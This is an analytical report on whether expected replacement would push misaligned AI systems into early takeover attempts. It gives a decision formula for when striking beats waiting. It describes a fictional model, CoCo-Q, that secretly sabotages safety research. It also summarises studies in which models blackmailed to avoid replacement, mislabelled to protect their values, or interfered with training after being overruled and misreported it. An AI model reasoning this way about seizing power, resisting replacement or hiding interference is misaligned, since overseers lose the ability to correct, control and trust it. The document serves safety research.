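# Whether the prospect of replacement would push AI systems into early, detectable takeover attempts

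## The question, and what each answer assumes

AI companies often retrain their leading models and replace them with stronger ones, sometimes within months. Some writers on AI risk ask how this turnover would affect a model whose goals conflict with those of its developers. If the model waited until it was strong enough to seize power, a newer model might replace it first, and the newer model might have different goals. The older model might therefore try to seize power early, even if it would probably fail.

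The hopeful view is that weaker systems would make the early attempts and fail visibly, so people would learn of the danger while they could still respond. One worry is that an early attempt would come before anyone had built defences against it. Another is that people would learn very little from failed attempts, so only the successful one would matter.

### Terms

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "alignment". Under one of them, "Takeover Avoidance", a system is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. Similarly, this report calls an AI misaligned if its goals conflict with what its developers and users intend. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, contrast misalignment with misuse, where a person intends the harm and the AI may do exactly what its designers built it to do. Saying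 that a model "wants" an outcome means that it picks plans by how well they bring that outcome about, and implies nothing about consciousness.

Scheming means hiding misaligned goals and behaving well in order to gain power later. A model that flatters users because training rewarded flattery, rather than to gain power, may be misaligned but is not scheming.

A takeover attempt is an action by which an AI system tries to gain control that humans could not reverse. Breaking into a company's servers or disobeying once is not a takeover attempt in itself, though either could be a step in a larger plan. A system could not count on success unless it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in power large enough to dominate the rest of the world.

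A model's successor is the newer, stronger model that replaces it. Obsolescence pressure is the incentive to act soon that comes from expecting stronger models to replace or overtake it. A model can be under heavy pressure and still do nothing. The pressure applies only to models whose goals extend beyond their own time in service, because a model whose only goal is to finish its current task loses nothing when a successor arrives.

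Redwood Research studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. Its *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional model under this pressure. In March 2028, an AI company has automated all of its software engineering with a model called CoCo-Q, and its safety teams are hurrying to prepare for the next model, CoCo-R. They have no idea whether CoCo-Q is scheming. CoCo-Q is in fact misaligned, and it has about nine months before CoCo-R goes into service that December. If CoCo-R's goals differ from its own, CoCo-Q will probably never get anything it has not secured by then.

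### The treacherous turn, and why replacement puts it in doubt

Older arguments about AI risk implied that early, failed takeover attempts were unlikely. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this view mainly to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom called the central event in this view the "treacherous turn".

The argument is that a misaligned system will behave well while it is weak, because humans could retrain it or switch it off if it revealed its goals. As it gets smarter, it behaves even better, because it understands more precisely what people want to see. Its good behaviour earns trust, which brings it wider access. Once it is strong enough that humans can no longer stop it, it acts on its own goals. Grey and Segerie compare this to *King Lear*, where the two elder daughters flatter their father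 until the kingdom is theirs and then strip him of everything.

If the argument is right, good behaviour from a capable system is weak evidence of good goals, since an aligned system and a patient schemer behave the same way until the schemer attempts a takeover. There would also be no failed attempts to learn from, because the schemer would wait until it was sure to win.

All of this assumes that an AI loses little by waiting. The system that behaves well today must survive with its goals intact until it can strike, or at least leave a successor that shares them. *Can the AI afford to wait*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, gives two reasons to doubt this. Further training may change the model's goals, either as a side effect or because developers deliberately apply alignment techniques. Developers may also drop the model for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, such as a rival model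 pulling ahead or the board firing the chief executive. The post's guess is that training is the larger risk in any given year. But a model could do even less to prevent being dropped, so that risk may set a minimum on how urgently it needs to act.

If waiting is dangerous enough, the first serious attempt could come from a much weaker system than the one in the older argument. The same post suggests that the "minimum viable takeover AI" would still be below human level at many cognitive tasks, superhuman at others, and prone to the kinds of bugs language models have now.

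The case for patience still holds in some circumstances. A scheming model plays along in training whatever its goal is, so training may put no particular pressure on that goal to change. (*Can the AI afford to wait* replies that there is then no particular pressure to preserve it either.) The successor might also have much the same goals. *How much overlap is there between the utility function of GPT-n and GPT-(n+1)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers both extremes. If the overlap is complete, the older model should accept shutdown and leave the attempt to its successor, which has the better chance. If the goals differ enough, the older model might try even at low odds, which would make a warning more likely. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that a model confident it could shape its successor's goals could do that instead of attempting a takeover.

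So frequent replacement makes waiting less attractive to some misaligned systems, but it does not refute the treacherous turn. How much less attractive depends on how far a system's goals overlap with its replacement's and on how quickly its odds of success would improve with time.

### Two senses of "warning shot"

Many people who have heard the arguments about AI catastrophe are waiting for more evidence. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* attributes this partly to the large gap between the harm AI does now and the harm it might do later. It describes warning shots as events that could settle the matter, often by causing harm well short of extinction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a wide range of possible warning shots, including an autonomous AI slowly gathering resources, a small-scale disaster, and an AI that attempts a misaligned action and fails.

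It helps to keep two senses apart:

- In the **strong** sense, a warning shot is a failed takeover attempt.
- In the **weak** sense, it is any plain real-world harm from misaligned behaviour. An AI bookkeeper that diverts money and hides the transfers would do.

A failed takeover attempt would show that a system aimed at lasting control and rated its chances highly enough to try. The crooked bookkeeper shows that a system did something its developers did not intend, which most people already believe can happen. Some AI disasters would not be warning shots in either sense. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the hypothetical example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon. In that case, the AI would have been serving its user's purpose.

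People who argue about whether there will be warning shots can easily mean different things by the term. One person may expect no failed takeovers, while another says warning shots have already begun and means weak ones. The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was a warning shot in the weak sense. A reader of *Preparing for a warning shot* commented that it fitted the post's description, "a non-existential public display of misalignment".

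Weak warning shots would occur even without the prospect of replacement, because models can still misjudge a situation or pursue a badly specified task. A run of them would therefore provide little evidence about whether that prospect drives AI systems to attempt takeover.

### Three positions

**Early failures warn us.** *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning* makes the hopeful case that a weak model which understands its situation has little reason to lie low and should act while it can. People should therefore expect misaligned systems at or below human level to try deceitful and destructive things, and these attempts will probably fail and be detected. The post imagines a failed plan that "only" kills 100,000 people and frightens the world into caution. It also concedes a sizable chance that development skips this stage, jumping from a quarter of human capability to three times human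 capability.

Part of the appeal is political. Governments tend to regulate after something has gone wrong, and *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that pauses or mandatory oversight may be open to discussion only after a concrete incident. A simpler reason is that scheming is dangerous because it is hidden, so anything that exposes a schemer is useful.

**We would be unprepared for an early attempt.** The same pressure that makes a takeover attempt less likely to succeed also makes it happen sooner, when monitoring is patchy and nobody has agreed on an emergency plan. An attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success would probably fail and serve as a warning, but it could also end human control permanently.

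*Can the AI afford to wait* is fairly optimistic about defending against weak attackers, since their flaws might allow some defences to work that a superintelligence would have foreseen and countered. But it cautions that a system could become far stronger than necessary in one of the traits that takeover requires while it waits for another to develop. Defences that assume the attacker is barely adequate in every respect could then fail. In 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* still listed a suitable emergency response plan, for AI projects and for the US government, among its open research questions.

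**Only the successful attempt matters.** In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that let people stop it at the last moment. Any visible, survivable disaster would then almost have to come from a much weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. AI companies could even blame the disaster on the system being too stupid and propose a smarter one as the remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares also do not expect harm to rise smoothly with capability, as it would if an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence destroyed a tenth of the planet.

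They also doubt that developers could learn much from a failure. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. They say no one can trace an AI model's misbehaviour this way, because its inner workings come from training rather than an engineer's design. Developers instead retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question in their title with "Maybe". They think a warning helps people who have prepared for it, but that almost nobody has done so.

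The hopeful reading and the worry about unpreparedness can both be true, because a takeover attempt that is likely to fail can still be a terrible risk. The sharper disagreement is over whether people would learn anything from a weak system's failure that they would use against a strong system.

### Five links in the hopeful reading

For replacement to produce a useful warning in the strong sense, five things have to happen.

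1. **The AI is under the pressure.** It has long-range goals, knows that a successor is coming, and expects the successor to want something different enough to matter.
2. **It responds with an open attempt.** In the Redwood story it does not. CoCo-Q never tries to take over, the company never learns that it was misaligned, and CoCo-R's deployment eventually leads to takeover. Commenters on *Can the AI afford to wait* disagreed about how well such a system would judge whether to wait. One expected anything with more than about a 5% chance of success to reason quite rationally. Another thought that competence about the world might not carry over to questions about a system's own values and future selves, so that some systems would break out too early and others would wait too long.
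3. **The attempt fails**, and leaves people able to respond.
4. **People notice and read it correctly.** They have to recognise an attempt at takeover, and not file it under software bugs or human hackers.
5. **They act in time.** The deadline is the arrival of a system that could succeed. If a successor is months away, the short interval that pressed the AI to act also limits how long people have to react.

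The whole argument is less likely to hold than any single step in it. If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it (an invented figure), all of them would hold about one time in three. Some steps also make others less likely. A very weak system is almost certain to fail, but its failure is easy to dismiss. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people dismissed escape attempts in laboratories partly because these were infrequent and the scenarios contrived. A stronger system's attempt would be harder to dismiss but less certain to fail.

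Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the question. Theory can test whether the pressure exists under stated assumptions, and when an open attempt would beat waiting. Simulations can test how the timing of attempts and their chance of failure change when many AI systems choose at once. Experiments can test whether present models act against their own replacement. In a 2025 Anthropic study that *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises, some models with access to a fictional company's emails sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Incidents, such as the one at the UK AI Security Institute that *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) covers, can test whether people notice when an agent oversteps and can establish why. The record of human responses to earlier warnings can test whether people who understand a danger act on it before the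 deadline.

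## When an AI facing replacement would gain by acting early

In the simplest version of the problem, a misaligned model that expects to be replaced can attempt takeover now or wait for a better chance that may never come. The choice depends partly on the odds of succeeding now or later, and partly on what the model would get if it never acted, which can be substantial.

### The action threshold

We can score each possible future by how well it meets the model's goals. Lasting control by the model scores 1, and a failed takeover attempt scores 0. An attempt now with a chance *p* of success is then worth *p* on average.

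Waiting can end in several ways:

- The model survives, with its goals intact, until a later attempt. Call the chance of this *r*, and call the later attempt's chance of success *p′*.
- The model never gets another attempt, and a successor takes over. Call the chance of a successor's takeover in that situation *q*. The model gets *s*, the value overlap.
- The model never gets another attempt, and humans stay in control. The model gets *b*, the value to it of a future under human control.

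Weighting each outcome by its chance gives the value of waiting:

*W* = *r* × *p′* + (1 − *r*) × (*q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *b*)

The model gains by attempting takeover now if *p* is greater than *W*, so *W* is the action threshold. The four cases below use invented numbers. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real system, and only the differences between the rows matter.

| Case | *r* | *p′* | *q* | *s* | *b* | Threshold |
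|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien successor | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Like-minded successor | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 26% |
| Better life under humans | 0 | – | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Good chance later | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.02 | about 48% |

With an alien successor, the model has no later chance to take over, and the successor would bring about nothing the model values. Waiting is worth something only because there is an even chance that humans stay in control, which the model values at 0.02. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01, and the model should act early if its chance of success is above 1%. If the successor would achieve half of what the model values, waiting is worth 0.25 more. If instead human control is worth 0.2 to the model, the threshold is 10%. In the last row, nearly all the value of waiting comes from the later attempt, which contributes 0.8 ×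 0.6, or 0.48.

If a model's chance of success improves gradually, it acts soon after that chance passes the threshold *W*, so its first attempt succeeds with a probability close to *W*. The model with an alien successor would fail about 99 times in 100, and the model with a good chance later would fail only about half the time. The best argument for the hopeful reading is that strong obsolescence pressure brings attempts forward to a point where they mostly fail. But this argument relies on gradual improvement. If one generation of models had a 0.5% chance of success and the next had a 30% chance, the new generation's first attempt would have a 30% chance of success even with a threshold of 1%.

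Even when the threshold is low, a model gains by acting early only if its chance of success exceeds it. A chance of one in ten thousand is below even the lowest threshold in the table.

### How much the successor wants the same things

The LessWrong question about GPT-n and GPT-(n+1) concerns the term *s*. Each model has a utility function, which scores outcomes according to the model's preferences. GPT-n benefits from its successor's better odds of a successful takeover only to the extent that their utility functions favour the same outcomes.

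A stronger successor raises the threshold if the model prefers its successor's rule to human rule (*s* is larger than *b*), and lowers it if the model prefers human rule. If *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold for the model with a like-minded successor climbs from 26% to about 45%, because a successor with similar goals will probably win. For the model with an alien successor, the threshold drops from 1% to 0.2%.

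In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects a model's values to be much closer to those of a model two generations later than to those of a given human, because the two models' architectures and training data have so much in common. He would expect the same of a similarly trained model from another company. But he thinks different training could make AI systems' motivations diverge heavily, perhaps more than human values do.

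*s* can be low even when the two models' goals are similar. In Carlsmith's example, a model wants paperclips and its successor wants blue paperclips. The successor must use some resources on paint, but it still makes paperclips, so the older model loses little. A successor that wants staples is worth nothing to the older model, though the two goals might look almost identical inside the network. Carlsmith also notes a standard worry in the field that small differences between goals can lead to enormous differences in outcome when a powerful system pursues them to the limit.

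Based on this argument, the LessWrong author suggests that developers could deliberately give systems approaching human-level ability goals that do not overlap, and replace them often. In the formula, frequent replacement lowers *r* and dissimilar goals lower *s*, which moves a model from the lower rows of the table towards the top one. The first attempt would then more likely come from a system too weak to succeed. The author expects many restrictions and open questions. An obvious one is that developers who could set a model's goals precisely would have less need of a warning, though varying goals blindly takes less skill than choosing good ones. Whether anybody should try to provoke early attempts is a separate question that depends on how a failed attempt changes the later risk.

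### What must hold for waiting to pay

The model with a good chance of success later has a threshold of 48% because it expects to survive and get stronger. *Scheming AIs* examines both expectations. In it, Carlsmith asks whether scheming would help a model achieve long-range goals, and most of the conditions for that must also hold for waiting to make sense.

The AI's goals must survive training. Some researchers expect a model's goals to stop changing once it deliberately aims at whatever training rewards, since training would then only need to improve its skill. Carlsmith compares this to a trillionaire offering an altruist billions for charity if he first stacks bricks in the desert for a million years. After every brick, a machine adjusts his brain to make good stacking more likely. The altruist can try to keep his values by stacking as well as possible, but Carlsmith doubts that this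 would work, because he would probably come to love well-stacked bricks and might no longer care about the charity.

A schemer's hidden goal might also "float around" during training, a point Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, because training doesn't favor one hidden goal over another if the model performs equally well with either. A model that began by wanting paperclips could end up wanting staples. It could try to prevent this by arranging its thinking so that any change to its goal would hurt its performance, which would steer training away from such changes. Carlsmith thinks this would be pretty hard for any system that is not wildly superhuman. The Effective Altruism Forum post on whether an AI can safely wait argues that the outcome depends on which ability comes first. If models learn to protect their goals before they can attempt takeover, training gives them no reason to hurry.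 If they learn it afterwards, the first attempt could be urgent and badly prepared.

Surviving one round of training is also not enough to give an AI a reason to wait. Carlsmith imagines a GPT-6 that wants to build a certain data structure but cannot escape its developers. GPT-7 will follow in a year and GPT-8 the year after, and only GPT-8 will be able to escape. GPT-6 may protect its goal through its own training by behaving well, but this does not make GPT-8 want the data structure. GPT-6 would need some influence over how its successors are trained, or successors that happened to share its goal. Without either, waiting gives it no later chance to achieve the goal. Attacking now would not help either, because *p* is close to zero. GPT-6 is therefore under as much obsolescence pressure as a model can be, but it still produces no warning.

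The later opportunity must also come soon enough to matter to the model. If it cares only about collecting gold coins over the next six months, and escape won't be possible for a year, it has no reason to scheme for that escape. Such impatience makes waiting less valuable, but it also makes an attempt now less valuable if taking over and using the power would take longer than the period the model cares about.

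Waiting also makes sense only if the model expects a decent share of power after a later takeover. Carlsmith describes a model at a second-tier company that foresees a general AI uprising in a few years. It could survive and join in, but by then many systems with different values would be competing for power, and it might get very little or none. If the model with a good chance of success later expected only a tenth of the power from that success, its threshold for acting early would fall from 48% to about 5%. Competition from other systems can therefore give a model reason to act early even when it is confident of surviving.

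The Effective Altruism Forum post treats the timing as a trade-off between "goal decay" and growing strength. Each month of training may leave less of the model's original goal but may also improve its chance of success. Suppose a model starts with a 10% chance, gains two percentage points a month, loses 5% of its remaining goal each month, and gets nothing if it never acts. It should wait until its chance reaches 38%, after 14 months. Another month would raise the chance to 40%, but 95% of 40% is 38%, so the model would gain nothing by waiting. If the goal decays at 10% a month instead, the model should act after four months, when its chance is 18%.

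A real system might not be able to keep to such a schedule. The post compares the problem to a philosophical puzzle in which Gandhi accepts payment to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to murder, and each pill makes him less reluctant to take the next. Similarly, a model that accepts a small change in its goals now, planning to act before the change gets large, may later have goals that give it no reason to act.

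Unlike decay, cancellation removes a model's chance all at once. Even a modest risk of cancellation limits what a model can gain by waiting for better odds. If a company has a 10% chance of dropping a model each year, a model with a 90% chance of succeeding now gains nothing by waiting another year, even if the wait would make success certain.

### Rivals

A model can also lose its chance to another AI that moves first. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) considers two systems that could each dominate the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer either prepares, the more likely the other is to act first. Each should therefore act when its overall chance of success is highest, even if that chance is slim. In the formula, a rival lowers *r*, and *q* becomes the chance that any other AI takes over.

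Sotala argues that the threshold for a first defection could vary considerably with the goals and assets of the AI systems involved. One reason is that the defector may only want more autonomy and the means to defend itself against stronger systems, rather than to take over the world. Such a move needs less power than a takeover and could come sooner. It would also be at most a warning shot in the weak sense.

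One of Sotala's scenarios, "the wars of the desperate AIs", comes close to the top row of the table. Many developers build misaligned systems that are not yet enormously capable. Each system reasons that another prototype may be stronger, and defects despite poor odds because its odds would be worse if it did nothing. Humans eventually contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage, a term Sotala uses for events that kill ten million people or more. Even a takeover attempt that falls far short of success can therefore be one of the worst events in history.

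### What failure costs

Scoring a failed attempt as 0 implicitly assumes that the model loses everything it would have gained by waiting, including whatever it would have gained if its successor or humans were in control. A model that its developers will delete next week may lose much less by failing, because the successor will arrive either way.

Let *f* be the score for a failed attempt. For a model with no later chance, the threshold becomes (*W* − *f*) / (1 − *f*). For the model with a like-minded successor, *W* is 0.26. If a failed attempt would destroy half of that value, *f* is 0.13 and the threshold falls to about 15%. If failure would change nothing, *f* is 0.26 and the threshold is zero, so any attempt is worth making. A model with no later chance therefore has a reason to hold back only if failing would leave it worse off.

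A failed takeover attempt would probably make things worse for a model whose successor shares its goals. The attempt would alert the developers, who might retrain the successor or guard it more closely. Carlsmith describes an older model that keeps up its pretence even though it can never escape, because exposure could spoil a later model's chances. A model whose successor has different goals lacks this reason to keep quiet. Differences in goals between generations therefore encourage early attempts, because the older model has less to gain by waiting and less to lose by failing.

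In the second essay of a later series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith gives a fuller account of the choice, which considers how satisfied the AI is with its best option short of seizing power, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it dislikes failing. His analogy is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company with even odds of getting away with it, but would have to lie and live on the run. She might refuse because she likes her job, objects to stealing or fears prison. A dislike of failure has a large effect when the threshold is low. If the model with an alien successor scored a failed attempt at −0.1, its threshold would rise from 1% to 10%.

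Carlsmith thinks classic arguments about AI risk could skip these considerations because they assumed a system that could take over so easily that it hardly needed to think about failing. Early attempts, by definition, lack a good chance of success, so the consequences of failure matter a great deal. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, made the related point that systems that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity have less motive to fight rather than cooperate, because they are less likely to win. Shulman suggested building systems whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, and committing credibly to narrow the gap between what such systems get by cooperating and what they would get by winning. Both measures raise *b* relative to the prize. *Consider granting AIs freedom* extends the idea to law, arguing that AI systems with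 legal freedoms would have less incentive to rebel. A model's alternatives to attacking depend partly on whether it could trust such an offer.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that faces a general risk of shutdown rather than a fixed replacement date. The AI earns one unit of reward at each step while it runs, and values each step 1% less than the one before. Humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down at every step. Its future is worth about 50 units under human control and about 99 after a takeover. It should therefore be willing to give up nearly 49 units to take over, which Saklakov describes as a strong incentive.

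But Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. Suppose instead that an attempt can fail, that failure means shutdown, and that trying carries no other penalty. The AI would then need odds better than 50 in 99, or about 51%, because it places such a high value on continued service. If shutdown were certain after the current step, continued service would be worth only one unit, and the threshold would fall to about 1%. On these numbers, an AI facing a small continuing risk of shutdown would be fairly cautious, but one facing certain, imminent replacement would attempt a takeover even at very poor odds. Saklakov's model cannot represent a schemer that bides its time, because nothing in the model changes as the AI waits, so the AI either confronts humans at once or never does.

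### The maximiser with nothing to lose

Some systems would act even if their chance of success was so low that no plausible defence could deter them. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all time and values each additional one equally. It could make a dozen in training before its developers caught it, or 10^70 if it took over. Carlsmith explains that such a model would scheme even if it was very unlikely to succeed, because almost any chance of making 10^70 paperclips outweighs the dozen.

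The same arithmetic applies when the model's last chance at takeover is about to expire. If human control is worth a dozen paperclips to it and its successor would pursue entirely different goals, *W* is about 10^−69. The model would attempt takeover with a one-in-a-billion chance of success because it has, in Carlsmith's phrase, "nothing else going on".

A pure maximiser is reckless only when it has no later chance to act. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving to make a later attempt with even odds, it would act now only if its chance of success exceeded 0.05%. It would therefore pass up a one-in-a-billion attempt today. Such a model could be the most patient kind of schemer until its replacement became certain.

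Most systems need not be like this. A model that wants to make at least one paperclip, and can make a dozen today, gains very little from controlling the galaxy. More resources would let it build spares and recheck its count, but Carlsmith thinks these benefits are unlikely to justify a risky plan. The same applies to a model that wants paperclips but also wants to satisfy its curiosity today. Similarly, many people would benefit from a billion dollars, but few try to start billion-dollar companies because the attempt is costly and usually fails.

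These goals raise *b* in the formula. If ordinary service gives a model 95% of what it wants, and it sees a 5% chance that a hostile successor takes over, its threshold is about 90%. But modest goals do not guarantee restraint. A model that wants only one paperclip gets nothing from human control if its developers never let it make any, so its *b* is zero, about the same as the maximiser's.

The claim that nearly any goal benefits from power is not enough to predict how a given system will act. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests the claim with decision theory and finds at least an element of truth in it, but suspects it may have limited predictive use, partly because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. Predicting an early takeover attempt requires knowing how much of what the system wants it can already get without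 one.

### Whether real systems would reason this way

The formula assumes the model has a settled goal. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post thinks fixed goals are extremely unlikely in AI systems. A system without fixed goals would not worry much about training changing them, so it would not rebel early for that reason. But Carlsmith raises the possibility that an AI might try to keep its options open before it knew what it valued, as people often seek power without a clear idea of what they want it for. Such an AI could not estimate *s*, because it would have no definite goals to compare with its successor's, but it might still resist being replaced. Carlsmith warns that this story risks reading human psychology into machines.

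A model might also have picked up what looks like a settled goal from reading about AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) claims in its subtitle that "AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment". Its test questions offer a model an aligned option and a misaligned one. In a question based on the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, the misaligned option is to train a successor to share the model's own values while making it look aligned with the official specification. If a model's answer depends on which stories about AI were in its training data, it is poor evidence that the model has weighed how much its values overlap with its successor's.

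Even a system with stable goals has to estimate its odds and reason well about its future, and two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum post disagreed about whether it would. The first pointed out that the post imagines the weakest AI that could take over, with all its flaws, and then assumes it is highly rational about when to strike. This commenter expected some systems to misjudge the moment, but still thought the rational calculation would help predict what systems do, especially more capable ones.

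The second commenter expected reckless behaviour only from systems too weak to be a real danger, meaning those with less than about a 5% chance of taking over. The first replied that training might never have selected systems for being good at answering questions about their own values and future selves.

Each of them is more convincing about some terms than others. Estimating *p* mostly requires understanding computers, institutions and people, which a system able to threaten humanity would need to understand well. Estimating *r* and *s* requires the system to predict how training will change its goals and how much it would value what a future model does. Models get plenty of feedback on whether their code runs, but hardly any on whether they were right to trust a successor. So even a system that judges its current chances accurately could badly misjudge what it would gain by waiting.

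At a threshold of 1%, the two commenters barely disagree, since both expect some recklessness from systems that weak. Their difference matters more at 26% or 48%. A system that overrates its odds acts too early and probably fails publicly, while one that underrates them doesn't act. The attempts people see would therefore come disproportionately from overconfident systems, especially when many systems are choosing at once.

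A model could also overestimate *r*. Carlsmith considers the possibility that playing along does not protect a model's goals, but that training makes the model believe it does, because models that believe it perform better. Such a model waits for a later attempt while training steadily replaces the goal it is waiting to pursue, and its developers may never learn that it had that goal.

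## What a model facing replacement could do instead of an open attempt

The prospect of replacement leads to a warning only if people can see how the model responds. CoCo-Q, the fictional model in Redwood Research's story, responds without anyone noticing.

In the story, most of the company's engineers have lost their old jobs. A few researchers direct large fleets of CoCo-Q agents, each about ten times as productive as the person it replaced. The safety teams have few ways to catch a scheming model. Research into models' inner workings has disappointed, and CoCo-Q reasons in a form that people cannot read. The company's tests of its own safeguards have also become unreliable, because a model playing the attacker may be holding back. There has been no major incident, so company leaders and governments see no need to slow down.

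CoCo-Q would like to take power, but it knows it has no reasonable chance against the company, let alone humanity. It does most of its work as asked, but it occasionally sabotages interpretability and alignment research, because that research might expose it or change its goals. Mistakes in this research are hard for people to spot. CoCo-Q also finds several security holes in its data centre, but none offers a good enough chance of taking control to justify the risk of getting caught. By the time CoCo-R replaces it, CoCo-Q has done little useful safety work for the company.

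CoCo-Q's chance of success is below its action threshold, so it gains nothing by attacking. But it still does damage, and company leaders take the lack of an incident as a reason to carry on.

### The quiet options

| Option | What the model gains | What it risks | Would people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Whatever its successor or humans happen to bring about | Nothing beyond replacement | No |
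| Weaken safety work a little | Less chance of exposure, and better odds for a misaligned successor | Retraining, or helping a successor with alien goals | Probably not, since it looks like ordinary poor work |
| Influence the successor's training | More value overlap | Exposure, or giving the successor the wrong goals | Sometimes, if someone checks |
| Persist outside the developer's control | A chance to act later | Exposure, and falling behind newer models | Quite likely if it fails |
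| Bargain with humans | Payment or better treatment | Revealing itself and getting nothing | Yes |
| Disclose its goals | Little, unless someone has promised a reward | Retraining or withdrawal | Yes, but they may not believe it |

The last column is guesswork because nobody can count the cases people missed. Any option that improves the model's prospects without a takeover attempt raises its action threshold. Models with good quiet options should therefore make fewer open attempts.

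Weakening safety work makes a successor's takeover more likely. That helps a model if the successor shares its goals, but hurts it if the successor has very different ones. CoCo-Q sabotages safety work anyway, following a rough rule that it is good to hold back research that could expose it. That rule makes sense while CoCo-Q is in service, but less so as its replacement gets closer.

A model that escaped its developer's control would survive its official replacement and might get a later chance to act. But a failed escape would probably cause more alarm than anything else on the list. Even a successful escape would leave the model short of money and computing power while its successors got stronger. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a follow-up to Redwood's post, raises the idea of a sanctuary where escaped schemers could retire on an allowance.

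### Three routes through a successor

A model that will never be strong enough to take over could still achieve its goals if a successor took over on its behalf. Redwood Research points out that the successor must take over, or prepare the way for a later model that does, and must also act to further the older model's goals. There are three ways this second condition could be met, and Redwood has doubts about all of them.

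**The successor has similar goals by default.** Carlsmith expects models a generation or two apart to have fairly similar values. Redwood is less sure. If training picks goals at random from the many that would lead to good performance, two misaligned models are unlikely to end up with the same ones. Developers could make a match even less likely by changing the training data between generations. Similar goals would almost never help a selfish model, because a model that wants pleasant inputs for itself gains nothing from a successor that wants its own pleasant inputs. Many models may also be unsure what they would value after reflection, which makes it harder to know whether a successor would agree. One reader replied that a model might instead expect misaligned systems to converge on similar values after reflection.

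**The older model could help its successor gain power and hope for a reward.** The successor would have to be misaligned, succeed in gaining power, and then see some reason to reward the older model despite never having agreed to. Because the two models cannot negotiate beforehand, Redwood guesses that trading with humans is generally more promising. It compares the older model to someone who betrays a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will be grateful, which has had mixed results.

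Redwood also mentions a stranger version, in which the model cooperates with other early schemers elsewhere in a very large universe. The model never communicates with them, but treats its own choice as evidence of theirs. This works only if the model accepts some controversial philosophical claims.

**The older model aligns the successor to itself.** How feasible this is depends on the model's role in training, which could range from scoring the successor's answers to running the whole process. But the model would have to do better than its developers, who failed to align it, and do so in secret and with less feedback. It may not know its own values well enough to pass them on. It could try to make the successor loyal to it instead, but that would also be hard to hide.

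Training has already produced the older model's goals once, which is a reason to expect similar goals to turn up again by accident, but this does not give the model a way to choose them.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on whether models would try to continue themselves through a successor. Hao and Ho trained five openly available models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. Different versions learned to identify with their weights (the numbers that training sets), the running process, their family of models, their goal or their preferences. The statements expressed no wishes or intentions. Each version was then asked how it would set up a more capable successor. In 96% of cases, the original models chose a successor that follows the human operator, and in 4% they chose one that would be their own continuation.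 The versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose continuation 43–48% of the time. Those that identified with their weights or the running process, which a successor cannot inherit, did so 10 or 11% of the time.

The same training affected how willing the models were to shut down. Versions that identified with their goal approved of the handover 95% of the time when the successor was an identical system, and 52% when it was an unrelated one. This roughly fits the argument about value overlap. But the models were answering multiple-choice questions about hypothetical situations, and they had no tools to act on their choices.

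In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed an instruction. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that developers would use a "non-compliant" label to train such refusals out of future models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When told instead that a "compliant" label would discourage refusals, it gave the wrong label only 16.7% of the time.

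These models were protecting their refusal to cause distress to AI systems or help with mass surveillance, which is very different from wanting power. The researchers chose cases that Claude models tend to care about, and the models they tested from other companies mislabelled far less often. But a model with worse goals could protect them in the same way, and a single wrong label looks like an ordinary mistake. The researchers found the pattern by changing the stated consequence and comparing the labels. Some models also stated their motive in their reasoning, which CoCo-Q's developers could not have read.

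In a second test by Lynch and colleagues, the model was the main research agent at a simulated AI company. It had objected to a planned change to a model, and the project lead had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid interference across 200 runs, though each interfered openly at least twice. In one of the runs where Gemini hid its interference, it reported that the run had succeeded and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly whether the summary had left anything out.

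The researchers were searching for failures, and Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, so we can infer little from the rates about ordinary use. Still, most of these models told people when they interfered, which a scheming model would avoid.

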